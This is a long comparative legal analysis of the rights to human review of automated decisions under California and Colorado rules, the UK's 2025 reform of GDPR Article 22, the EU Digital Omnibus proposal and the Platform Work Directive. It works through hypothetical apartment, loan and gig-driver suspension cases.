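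The word "solely" limits the exception somewhat, since software that also predicts whether an applicant will leave within a year arguably assesses something other than ability. The condition that the software works is less useful to an individual applicant, because a test can predict performance well across thousands of applicants and still score one CV wrongly. The exception makes most sense where a large employer has a well-validated test and would otherwise rely on tired recruiters skimming applications, but even that employer could review the few cases where an applicant points to a specific mistake.

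**Work allocation and pay.** A similar exception covers software that a business uses solely to assign work or set pay, again if it works and does not discriminate unlawfully. Workers keep the right to information but cannot opt out or appeal. Foodinho's ranking of couriers might well qualify, unless a court found it discriminatory, as one in Palermo did. Italy fined Foodinho for not giving couriers a way to reach a human, which California would not require under this exception. The exception does not cover suspensions or dismissals, so workers would still have the right either to opt out of those decisions or to appeal them.

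In hiring and work allocation, then, California's exceptions displace both the prior human decision and any later review.

### Colorado's first law, which never applied

Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI act, which regulated "high-risk" systems. The law firm Alston & Bird summarises these as systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. People could appeal an adverse decision, and the appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. A company did not have to offer an appeal that was against the person's interests, for instance because delay might endanger their life.

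These qualifications were fairly narrow. It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to read a rental application, and the act made no exception for expense.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler). Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and in October 2025 he assembled a working group to revise it. According to Schwent, a lawyer at Clark Hill, the group included industry representatives and experts in civil rights and privacy, met behind closed doors, and agreed unanimously on a plan in March 2026. Meanwhile, the AI company xAI had challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

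Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act. The new law dropped several duties, including the duty to carry out impact assessments.

### What the new Colorado law gives people

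The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to more decisions than California's regulations or Article 22. It applies when software's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A company therefore cannot avoid the act just by having an employee make the final choice.

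After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. Under the act's definition, the reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must understand the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". The definition doesn't specify how much time the reviewer should have.

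Some people have no right to this review because of who made the decision or why. The act covers insurance and healthcare, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate state law against unfair discrimination by algorithms, and it exempts most healthcare organisations except as employers. It does not count activities involving fraud-prevention technology as consequential decisions, and it covers work only where there is, or may be, an employment relationship. An Uber driver suspended for suspected fraud while working as an independent contractor would fall outside the act on both grounds.

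Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be corrected or the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The act covers most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state, but the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 to implement it in the first budget year, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

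The act also requires the attorney general to issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The department published a draft in August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. It had apparently not issued final rules by early December. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the act itself.

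### When is a review too expensive?

The main exception to human review in Colorado is the new condition "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. The trade association NetChoice wants reasonableness to depend on decision volume, the company's size, cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes most of these factors but does not list volume separately. It adds how serious and reversible the harm is and how useful the evidence would be. The company must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

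This test is probably harder for companies to meet than the one the Austrian authority applied to Unsere Wasserkraft, and the review it concerns is cheaper. A company that has to review only the refusals people contest will find it difficult to argue that review is too expensive, unless contesting becomes very common.

The August draft presumes that review is reasonable if a refusal is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company can rebut this presumption by showing that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. A landlord could use the last ground to avoid review by never making exceptions to its income limit, then arguing that review could not change the outcome for anyone below it.

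One of the draft's examples has the same weakness. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. Her review could have succeeded only if the software had malfunctioned. This is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires reviewers to consider the available primary evidence.

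The August draft is otherwise strict. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer may not use automated decision-making software for the review. The company must answer within 45 days with reasons specific to the case, and keep a record of who reviewed the decision, when, and with what evidence. With such records, the Dutch court could have resolved many of its open questions about Uber's team in Krakow.

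In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the October version still requires more than the act does. He writes that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. He omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output, both of which are in the act's definition.

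Crenshaw's objection to the October draft's test for "materially influence" is better. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at an output about the person and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because it also covers careful reviewers who reached the same conclusion independently, and so gives companies less reason to use such reviewers. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently considered substantial information, and the company has the records, which the applicant lacks.

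In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) proposed a test of whether a human can in practice override the software, regardless of how often they do. Uber's team in Krakow might have passed that test, since its members could keep an account open. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) also wanted decisions with meaningful human involvement to fall outside the act, because the act leaves "non-de minimis" undefined.

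Consumer groups think the rules are already too easy to avoid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, welcomed the proposed rules as a step forward, but its counsel Kara Williams testified in October that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". In July, EPIC (2026) and two other groups had asked the department to close loopholes in the act. The department can define "commercially reasonable" narrowly in the rules, but it cannot remove the phrase from the act.

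### One refused apartment under three laws

Suppose a man applies online for an apartment owned by a company with several thousand units. The company's own software reads his two-week pay slip as a full month's pay, calculates that he cannot afford the rent and rejects him within a minute.

| | California | Colorado | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | Opt-out, unless the company offers an appeal | Notice that the company uses the software | Human decision, unless an exemption applies |
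| After the refusal | Appeal, if the company chose to offer one | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | Human intervention, if the company relies on contract or consent |
| If an employee had properly considered the case first | Outside the rules | Still covered if the software materially influenced the decision | Generally outside Article 22 |

Any competent reviewer who saw the pay slip would correct the mistake, so the outcome depends on whether the man can reach one in time. In Europe, under the strict reading of "necessary", an employee would probably have had to review his case before the refusal. Under a looser reading, the man would have to request a review afterwards, as he would in Colorado or with a Californian company that offers appeals. By then, someone else may have rented the apartment. Colorado's August draft would suspend a refusal during the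 review "where possible", but a landlord may well say it cannot keep an apartment empty for up to 45 days.

Colorado's separate privacy act may also let him opt out of the profiling beforehand. But the two laws have different scopes, and FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, warns that someone could lack an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal if only one of them covers the decision.

If the software instead read his pay correctly, but he has savings that would cover two years' rent, correcting his data would not help him. A Californian reviewer with authority to overturn the refusal, or a European reviewer, could consider the savings, but neither would have to let him have the apartment. Colorado's August draft gives conflicting examples. In one about renewing a lease, the reviewer has to consider evidence that the software lacked, but the store-card example suggests that the reviewer can stop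 after confirming that the software applied the company's threshold correctly.

The laws differ most if the man was applying for a job with the same company and the software misread his years of experience. In Colorado, he could still correct the data and ask for a review, which the company would have to provide unless it could show that a review was commercially unreasonable. In Europe, he could insist on human intervention if the rejection significantly affected him and the company relied on the contract or consent exemption. In California, if the software met the conditions of the hiring exception, the employer could tell him how the software had scored him and leave the rejection in place without anyone reading his application.

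## The United Kingdom's new law and the EU's proposed rewrite of Article 22

After leaving the European Union, Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR. On 5 February 2026 it replaced the article with rules that let software make most significant decisions without a contract or consent exemption, provided the person can get human review afterwards. The EU is considering a narrower change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exemption even where a human could have made the decision. The member states have since softened that text, and the European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

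### Why most British decisions no longer need an exemption

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. This is roughly the old threshold, but anyone assessing human involvement must now also consider how far profiling led to the decision. A bank will therefore find it hard to avoid the rules by having an employee automatically approve decisions based on credit scores.

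The new articles, unlike the old one, contain no general prohibition, so a company does not need an exemption to make an ordinary automated decision. It still needs one of the legal grounds that the UK GDPR requires for any use of personal data, but it can now rely on its own "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests outweigh them. Under the old Article 22, legitimate interests alone could not justify a solely automated decision with significant effects. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

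A bank that relied on the contract exemption gains fairly little from the UK's new law. It no longer has to argue that automation is necessary, but it must still give applicants human review on request, as before. Credit agencies gain more. In Austria, KSV1870 breached Article 22 because it had neither a contract with the man it scored nor his consent. A British agency in the same position could rely on its legitimate interests and offer him the safeguards. It might not have to offer them, because UK courts do not have to follow the CJEU's 2023 ruling that a score can itself be a decision.

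The Act introduced a legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which a controller does not have to weigh its interests against the person's. Article 22B bars solely automated significant decisions that rely even partly on this ground. This restriction seems sensible, because otherwise software could decide alone in cases where nobody had considered the person's interests. But a bank that screens applicants for fraud can probably avoid it by relying on ordinary legitimate interests and weighing those interests against the applicant's.

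### Where contract and consent still matter

The rest of Article 22B concerns special categories of data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. For example, if a lender's software finds monthly union dues in an applicant's bank statements, and the dues play any part in a solely automated decision, the lender must meet one of two conditions.

One is explicit consent, which requires the decision to rest "entirely" on data processing that the applicant has explicitly consented to. Read literally, this means she must consent to the use of her salary and rent as well as the dues. The GDPR is less demanding here, because a lender can use the contract exemption for the decision as a whole and ask for explicit consent only to its use of the sensitive data.

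The alternative has two requirements. The decision must be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law, and the use of the data must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A private lender will rarely be able to meet the second requirement for a car loan. The contract exemption therefore remains in UK law only as part of a condition that most companies cannot meet.

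Many lenders will find it easier to remove the dues before the software scores the application, which also protects the applicant's privacy. Spending that is only indirect evidence of something sensitive, such as regular payments to a pharmacy, is harder to handle because the Act does not define how strong such evidence must be.

### The safeguards that apply to everyone

Article 22C covers every significant decision that software makes alone, whatever the legal ground. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

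The UK rule is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it gives everyone the right to human review. The GDPR ties its safeguards to the exemptions. A company that automates a decision without an exemption is breaking the law, but Article 22(3) does not expressly give the person affected a right to have someone review the result.

Most of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam worked in Britain. Under the new law, Uber could let software suspend a British driver, but it could not tell the driver that the decision was final, which is what it told the four drivers in that case. The law also gives companies less reason to pretend that a human decided. Uber needed its team in Krakow to count as real reviewers, because otherwise it would have needed an exemption. A British company that admits its decisions are automated now only has to provide the safeguards. It still has some reason to claim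 meaningful human involvement, because it could then avoid the safeguards too.

The Act requires information about the decision but does not mention reasons. Without reasons, the rejected credit card applicants in Berlin and Hamburg could not contest their refusals. Applicants in Britain can still ask about the logic of a decision through their separate right of access, but they may have to make another request and wait for the answer.

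The second point is the quality of the review. Article 22A refers to "meaningful" human involvement in the original decision, while Article 22C requires only "human intervention" afterwards, so a company might argue that a lighter check is enough at the review stage. This would make little sense, because a person cannot really contest a decision before a reviewer who has no power to change it. The rules for the police are more explicit. A police force may withhold the safeguards for a listed reason, such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, only if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with "meaningful human involvement".

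Under this police rule, a human has to review the decision without being asked, and the person affected may not know it was made. Parliament could have required the same for refused loans, although the number of cases would make it far more expensive.

The intelligence services have a much looser test. For them, a decision is "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

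### What ministers can redefine

Article 22D lets the government change parts of this system by regulations that both houses of Parliament must approve. A minister can declare that a certain kind of human involvement is or is not meaningful, or that a certain kind of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect, which can widen or narrow the right to review. The minister's power over safeguards is mostly limited to strengthening them, by adding new ones, specifying how they must work and ruling out inadequate ones. It does not extend to amending Article 22C itself.

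The powers over definitions matter more, because people whose cases fall outside the definitions lose all the safeguards. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supported the reform while it was still a bill. In its briefing, it counted "initial credit eligibility checks" among the low-risk uses that it said make up most automated decision-making. That description fits a check that tells someone how likely they are to get a loan and leaves them free to apply, but it fits poorly when the check ends the application. If a minister accepted techUK's view without making this distinction, some rejected borrowers would lose human review through the law's scope rather than through an exemption.

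The ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026, nearly eight weeks after the rules took effect. Guidance cannot change the Act, but companies will use it to work out what a reviewer has to do. According to Erskine-Fox, the new rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a bank's refusal of a loan in January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the changes and the looser rules on reusing data to train AI as together the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

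### The Commission's proposal

How far UK and EU law diverge depends partly on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) presents them as technical changes that would lower the cost of compliance while achieving the same objectives. The part postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules has become law, but the part on data protection has not.

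The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22. The first would replace the person's "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that controllers may make such decisions "only where" one of the three exemptions applies. The second would specify in the contract exemption that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

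Critics objected to both changes. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued that the first change turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also saw a move away from the general ban.

The new opening would still forbid controllers to automate decisions where no exemption applies, so this objection to it is weaker than it looks. It might even have settled the old dispute about whether a person has to invoke Article 22 before it binds anyone, since it is addressed to controllers. But the critics have a point about interpretation, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

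The added phrase would make more difference. On the strict reading of "necessary", a bank cannot use the contract exemption if its loan officers could do the job effectively. Under the Commission's text, their ability to do the job would not rule out the exemption. EDRi argued that this would significantly expand controllers' discretion, and that seems right.

The Commission also proposed a change to another article that could have affected human review, because people who cannot find out how software judged them have little to tell a reviewer. The change would have let controllers refuse a request for access to personal data if someone was abusing this right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The Uber and Ola drivers had requested their data partly to help show that they were employees, which a company could have called an abuse. A later draft by the member states replaced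 the quoted phrase with a test of whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention.

### Did the member states drop the change?

The member states negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose presidency circulated a first compromise text on 20 February 2026. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to "the architecture of Article 22" appeared to be gone. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also reported that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present".

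The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, restores the person's right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. The Council apparently also removed the phrase the Commission had added to the contract exemption. But Recital 38, in the preamble, still says that a controller may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it.

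EDRi may have paid more attention to the February text's articles than to its preamble, or the Council may have restored the sentence in the spring. The Council treated the definition of personal data similarly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favoured the Commission's version, complains that the Council deleted a new test from the article and left its substance only in a recital.

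Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. A recital would therefore be a smaller obstacle than a phrase in the article itself if the CJEU wanted to hold that "necessary" in Article 22 means objectively indispensable, as it does in Article 6(1)(b). Still, Article 22 does not define the word, and a court would need a good reason to ignore a recital that directly addresses the question.

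On 11 February, the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in which they asked for Article 22 to remain a prohibition, as Cuatrecasas reported. The June draft largely meets this request, since it keeps the wording that, in their view, the CJEU has already read as a prohibition. However, the prohibition would protect fewer people if its main exemption became easier to use.

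The member states' ambassadors could not agree on 7 October but approved a 179-page mandate, numbered 14756/26, two weeks later. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a duty on the Commission to report on the burden for small companies. White's summary of the mandate, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The June wording may well have survived, although a short summary can easily miss a change to one article in so long a text.

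Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the news site netzpolitik.org. Germany mainly objected that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in early October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps there as still far apart. In March the heads of government asked for a deal before the end of 2026, but they will not get one by then, and the current Article 22 will apply for some time yet.

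### What "necessary" would still rule out

If a refused applicant can no longer point to the bank's loan officers as an alternative to its software, "necessary" has to mean something else. Recital 38 of the June draft suggests it could mean that the controller should use the less intrusive method where several equally effective automated ones exist. The bank would then have to compare its software with other software rather than with a person.

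This could still help some people. Foodinho, the delivery company, had a second round of shift booking that did not use its courier score, so it would have to explain why it could not fill every shift that way. An energy supplier that rejects customers on an agency's score might have to explain why its software could not check the supplier's own records for unpaid bills instead. Unsere Wasserkraft says its staff now do this by hand.

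But if the agency's score predicts unpaid bills slightly better than the company's own records do, the two methods are not equally effective, and the company can keep using the score, even though it is more intrusive. An applicant would have trouble proving that the records work just as well, because the company has the data on both methods.

A court could also read the recital narrowly. It establishes only that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent automation, so a judge might still treat that possibility as one factor. If a small bank refuses five applications a week and its loan officers have time to spare, the judge might find automation unnecessary. The sentence about automated methods makes this reading harder to defend. It requires a bank to choose the less intrusive of two programs, and it would be odd to leave out the option of using an employee if the bank were expected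 to consider that too.

The European Data Protection Board would probably also have a say. The June draft keeps the board's task of issuing guidelines on when Article 22 permits decisions based on profiling. The board interpreted necessity strictly in its guidelines on Article 6(1)(b), so the dispute could continue after the legislators finish.

### Certainty for companies

Companies have a reasonable complaint about the current law. In 2025 the Austrian authority accepted an estimate of staff hours as proof of necessity, while in 2026 a Berlin court required a credit check to be indispensable under the neighbouring provision. A lender operating in both countries cannot know whether its software is legal until someone complains. The June draft gives legal certainty as the reason for the recital. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv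 complained that the Council had taken the package a step in entirely the wrong direction.

However, a strict rule could be just as certain. The EU could let software approve loans but require a person to review every refusal, and lenders would know exactly what the law required. The advantage specific to the Commission's version is that it would lower companies' costs. That is a legitimate aim, and borrowers may benefit too, since they ultimately pay for loan officers through their interest rates. But lower costs are a separate justification from certainty, and they have to outweigh what refused applicants lose.

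The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Whether that is true of Article 22 depends on the country. The change would mostly confirm what companies do in countries such as Austria, where authorities already apply a permissive reading, but where a court would have applied the strict reading, it would remove a duty to have someone look at the case before refusing it.

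### A freelance translator applies for a loan

Suppose a financially healthy freelance translator applies for a loan on a bank's website. Her clients pay her irregularly, but the bank's software counts only regular monthly payments as income. It therefore puts her earnings at a third of the true figure and rejects her application within seconds. Any loan officer who looked at her tax return would see the mistake.

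| | GDPR today | GDPR under the June draft | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank needs to automate the refusal | An exemption, probably contract | An exemption, probably contract | An ordinary legal ground, such as legitimate interests |
| Does it matter that a loan officer could have decided? | Yes, on the strict reading | Probably not | No |
| Human review after the refusal | On request | On request | On request |
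| If the software also used health data | Explicit consent to the use of that data, or a law serving a substantial public interest, as well as the exemption | The same | Explicit consent to all the data used, or a contract or law combined with substantial public interest |

If today's GDPR is read permissively, all three sets of rules treat her the same way. The software refuses her, and she has to ask for a person, send in her tax return and hope that the reviewer has the authority to act on it. Only the strict reading of the current GDPR would require a loan officer to review her file before the bank refused her. The EU's revision would probably rule out that reading, and the UK's new law already does.

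Her position changes if the bank relies heavily on a credit agency's score instead of assessing her income itself. The June draft's looser definition of "necessary" would not help the agency much, because the agency has no contract with her. It would still need her explicit consent or a suitable law. In Britain, the agency could rely on its legitimate interests. A bank in London could therefore refuse her because of a score that, by the Austrian authority's reasoning, an agency in Vienna could not lawfully calculate for that purpose without her consent.

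## The EU Platform Work Directive: human decisions without exemptions

The EU's member states want to make the GDPR's contract exemption easier to use, but in 2024 they agreed to a law that omits it for people who work through apps such as Uber and Glovo. Under Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 met the deadline.

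### What happened to the exemptions

Article 10(5) has no exemption for contracts, consent or decisions authorised by law. A platform that lets software suspend a courier therefore cannot defend itself by calculating how many staff it would need to do the work by hand, as Unsere Wasserkraft did. According to the directive's preamble, losing an account is so serious for platform workers that a human should "always" make that decision.

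The preamble also says that platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data at all, because workers often cannot refuse it without harming their relationship with the platform. Unions cannot waive the requirement for a human decision either. Collective agreements may depart from the directive's rules on health, safety and consultation, but they may only add more specific protection on human oversight and review.

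The directive requires a human decision on some matters that affect a worker's income, but not on prices. Software can still set fares and assign orders, and a platform can still try to use the GDPR's contract exemption for this. *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (Savickas, 2026) reports that ministers in Lithuania disagreed about whether a person or an algorithm should set prices.

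The boundary is unclear, because the preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through an account, including limits on access to assignments. Foodinho's score arguably imposed such a restriction by shutting low-ranked couriers out of the busiest slots. But nobody could decide separately on every courier's place in every queue, and the directive elsewhere allows software to assign tasks under human supervision.

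Workers get an explanation and a review on request for decisions about pay and assignments, whether software takes the decision or only supports it. In the Amsterdam case, Uber owed no explanation to the driver it had interviewed, because a human had really been involved in the decision. The directive would require an explanation even with that involvement.

### One suspension, step by step

Suppose a ride-hailing driver in Milan takes a long detour around a closed road, and the platform's software flags the trip as suspected fraud. Italy is one of the four countries that met the deadline. If its law follows the directive, the platform had to tell the driver, by his first working day, the grounds on which it suspends accounts and the main factors its software considers.

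The software can send the alert to an employee but cannot block the account. The directive sets surprisingly few requirements for this employee. Article 10(5) requires only that "a human being" make the decision to suspend. Article 10(2) requires more, but only for the overseers who supervise the software and, at least every two years, evaluate its effects on workers. Platforms must have enough of these overseers, with the competence, training and authority to do their job, including the authority to override automated decisions. Article 10(2) also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing it, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

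A court would probably require the person making the decision to do more than click to approve it. Under the GDPR, a decision that an employee merely signs still counts as solely automated, and it would be odd if the same signature satisfied a directive meant to give workers more protection. But the drafters could have avoided this uncertainty by applying the standard for overseers to the person who suspends the driver.

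If the employee does suspend him, the platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. It must also name a competent contact person with whom he can discuss the facts, so he can explain that the road was closed. Three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case apparently had no chance to explain themselves.

He can also ask for a review, or have a representative ask for him. The platform then has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but it does not expressly require a person to carry out the review, let alone someone other than the employee who suspended him. It also does not lift the suspension in the meantime, so someone paid by the ride could go two weeks without income from the platform.

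If the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate him. On a literal reading, these two weeks run from the original decision, while the two weeks for the reply run from his request. If he requests a review a week after the suspension, the deadline for correcting a wrongful decision falls a week before the deadline for replying to him. This may be a drafting slip, but it gives platforms a reason to investigate early.

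If he is still suspended, he can go to court, and the court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material. The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce the data protection parts of these rules and can impose fines up to the same maximum. Italy's authority has already fined Foodinho twice.

### Fraud, delay and cost

The directive has no exception for emergencies, and even an automatic one-hour block appears to be a restriction that a human must decide on. Platforms object that they sometimes have to act at once, for example when an alert at two in the morning suggests that a stranger may be driving passengers on a stolen account.

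This is less impractical than it sounds, because the directive requires a human decision but not a finished investigation. An employee on night duty can look at the alert, block the account on the evidence available, send the reasons and leave the rest of the investigation until morning. The delay is a few minutes, provided someone is on duty.

Foodinho's temporary blocks in 2022 give a rough idea of the cost of human review. There were about 148 a day, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 9,000 hours a year, about the same as keeping one person on duty around the clock. The company would need more staff on busy evenings, but the expense would be modest for a business with thousands of couriers. A small platform would find it harder, because it would need someone awake at night even if only two alerts came in.

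The objection is more convincing for simple rules. When software blocks a courier because a document has expired, an employee who confirms the date adds little. The employee might notice that the courier uploaded a new document the day before, but software could check for that too. In such cases, the directive probably leads to many pointless reviews and a few useful ones.

ERR's *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports that, during the consultation on Estonia's draft law, the delivery platform Wolt asked for exceptions where the algorithmic management rules would undermine fraud prevention or reveal trade secrets. The Estonian Employers' Confederation also wanted exceptions, arguing that algorithmic management helps prevent fraud.

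A general fraud exception that covered suspensions would remove human decisions in cases like those of the Amsterdam drivers, where workers have needed them most. It would also conflict with Article 10(5), because member states may add to the directive's protection but not reduce it. Trade secrets are an even weaker reason for an exception, because a platform can have an employee decide on a suspension without publishing its fraud rules, and courts that order disclosure must be able to protect confidential evidence.

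*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives some evidence of how mistaken deactivations harm workers. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, come from outside the EU, and don't show how many of the mistakes an employee would have caught beforehand. But if they are even roughly right, platforms' losses from fraud have to be weighed against the income that a large number of honest workers lose.

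Some of Wolt's other objections were more reasonable. The Estonian draft required "continuous" human oversight, and Wolt wanted "regular" oversight at set intervals. The directive does not use the word "continuous", so Estonia could probably have accepted regular oversight for general supervision, though not for individual suspensions. Wolt also wanted the duty to change or switch off a system to apply only when doing so was proportionate. The directive already has a similar limit, since it requires such steps only "if appropriate".

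### Which countries met the deadline?

Only four member states met the deadline to implement the directive, Stawiska (2026) reported the day after it passed, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, excluding Lithuania, whose parliament adopted its package that day, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The count of four slightly overstates compliance, because the directive required the rules to be in force by the deadline and Lithuania's apply only from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

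About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Finland's government submitted its bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to present a draft before the deadline.

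The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting a directive into national law, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. But the fines go to the EU and don't help a suspended driver. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Those in most of the EU, including Uber's drivers in the Netherlands, therefore still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has a contract exemption.

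### Do self-employed workers get a human?

Most platforms treat their workers as self-employed. The directive makes this harder by presuming that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. But the requirement that a human decide on suspensions covers everyone who does platform work, whether or not they are employees.

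The rights in Article 11 are narrower because they do not apply to "business users", a term from a separate EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints. If a self-employed driver counts as a business user, a human must still make any decision to suspend them, but the driver has no right under the directive to written reasons, a contact person or a reply within two weeks.

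Platforms may well use this. In ERR's *Bolt*, a manager at the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt says that nobody on its platform has an employment contract and that its drivers are "business partners" who use the platform to find customers. This description helps Bolt deny that the drivers are employees, and could also help it argue that they are business users. Courts would have to decide whether a driver whose fares the platform sets is really running a business on it.

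National laws may add gaps. Estonia's ministry aimed for the minimum the directive allows. Its draft required a human to make significant decisions about accounts, but the Estonian Trade Union Confederation complained that it required platforms to inform only workers with employment contracts about automated systems. If the final act kept that limit, it falls short of the directive, which also entitles self-employed workers to this information. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status.

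Subcontracting could also make it unclear who made a decision. A courier may have a contract with a small fleet company that blocks her on an instruction generated by the platform's software. The directive requires member states to give her the same protection as someone who contracts with the platform directly. For food delivery, the Bundesrat suggested the simpler solution of requiring platforms to employ their couriers themselves.

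### A human decision, or a human signature?

Bolt and Wolt did not expect Estonia's bill to seriously change how they operate, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). They may already have people deciding on suspensions, they may have been thinking mainly about employment status, or the rule may be easy to satisfy on paper.

Removing the exemptions creates an incentive for nominal human sign-off. A British platform can now admit that software suspended a driver, but under the directive it would be admitting a breach. A platform that does not want to pay for real human decisions therefore has to present an employee's click of approval as one.

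However, a platform gains less from pretending that a human made the decision than it did under the GDPR alone, because it must still give most workers reasons and a review on request. At worst, these workers get roughly what they would have had under the contract exemption, but with firmer deadlines. A driver who counts as a business user has more to lose from a nominal human decision, because they don't get the later review either.

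An authority would need platforms' internal records to find out whether human decisions are nominal. An employee who suspends 100 drivers in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a trip history. A high rate of agreement with the software would prove little on its own, so it would help to mix in known false alerts and count how many the employees catch.

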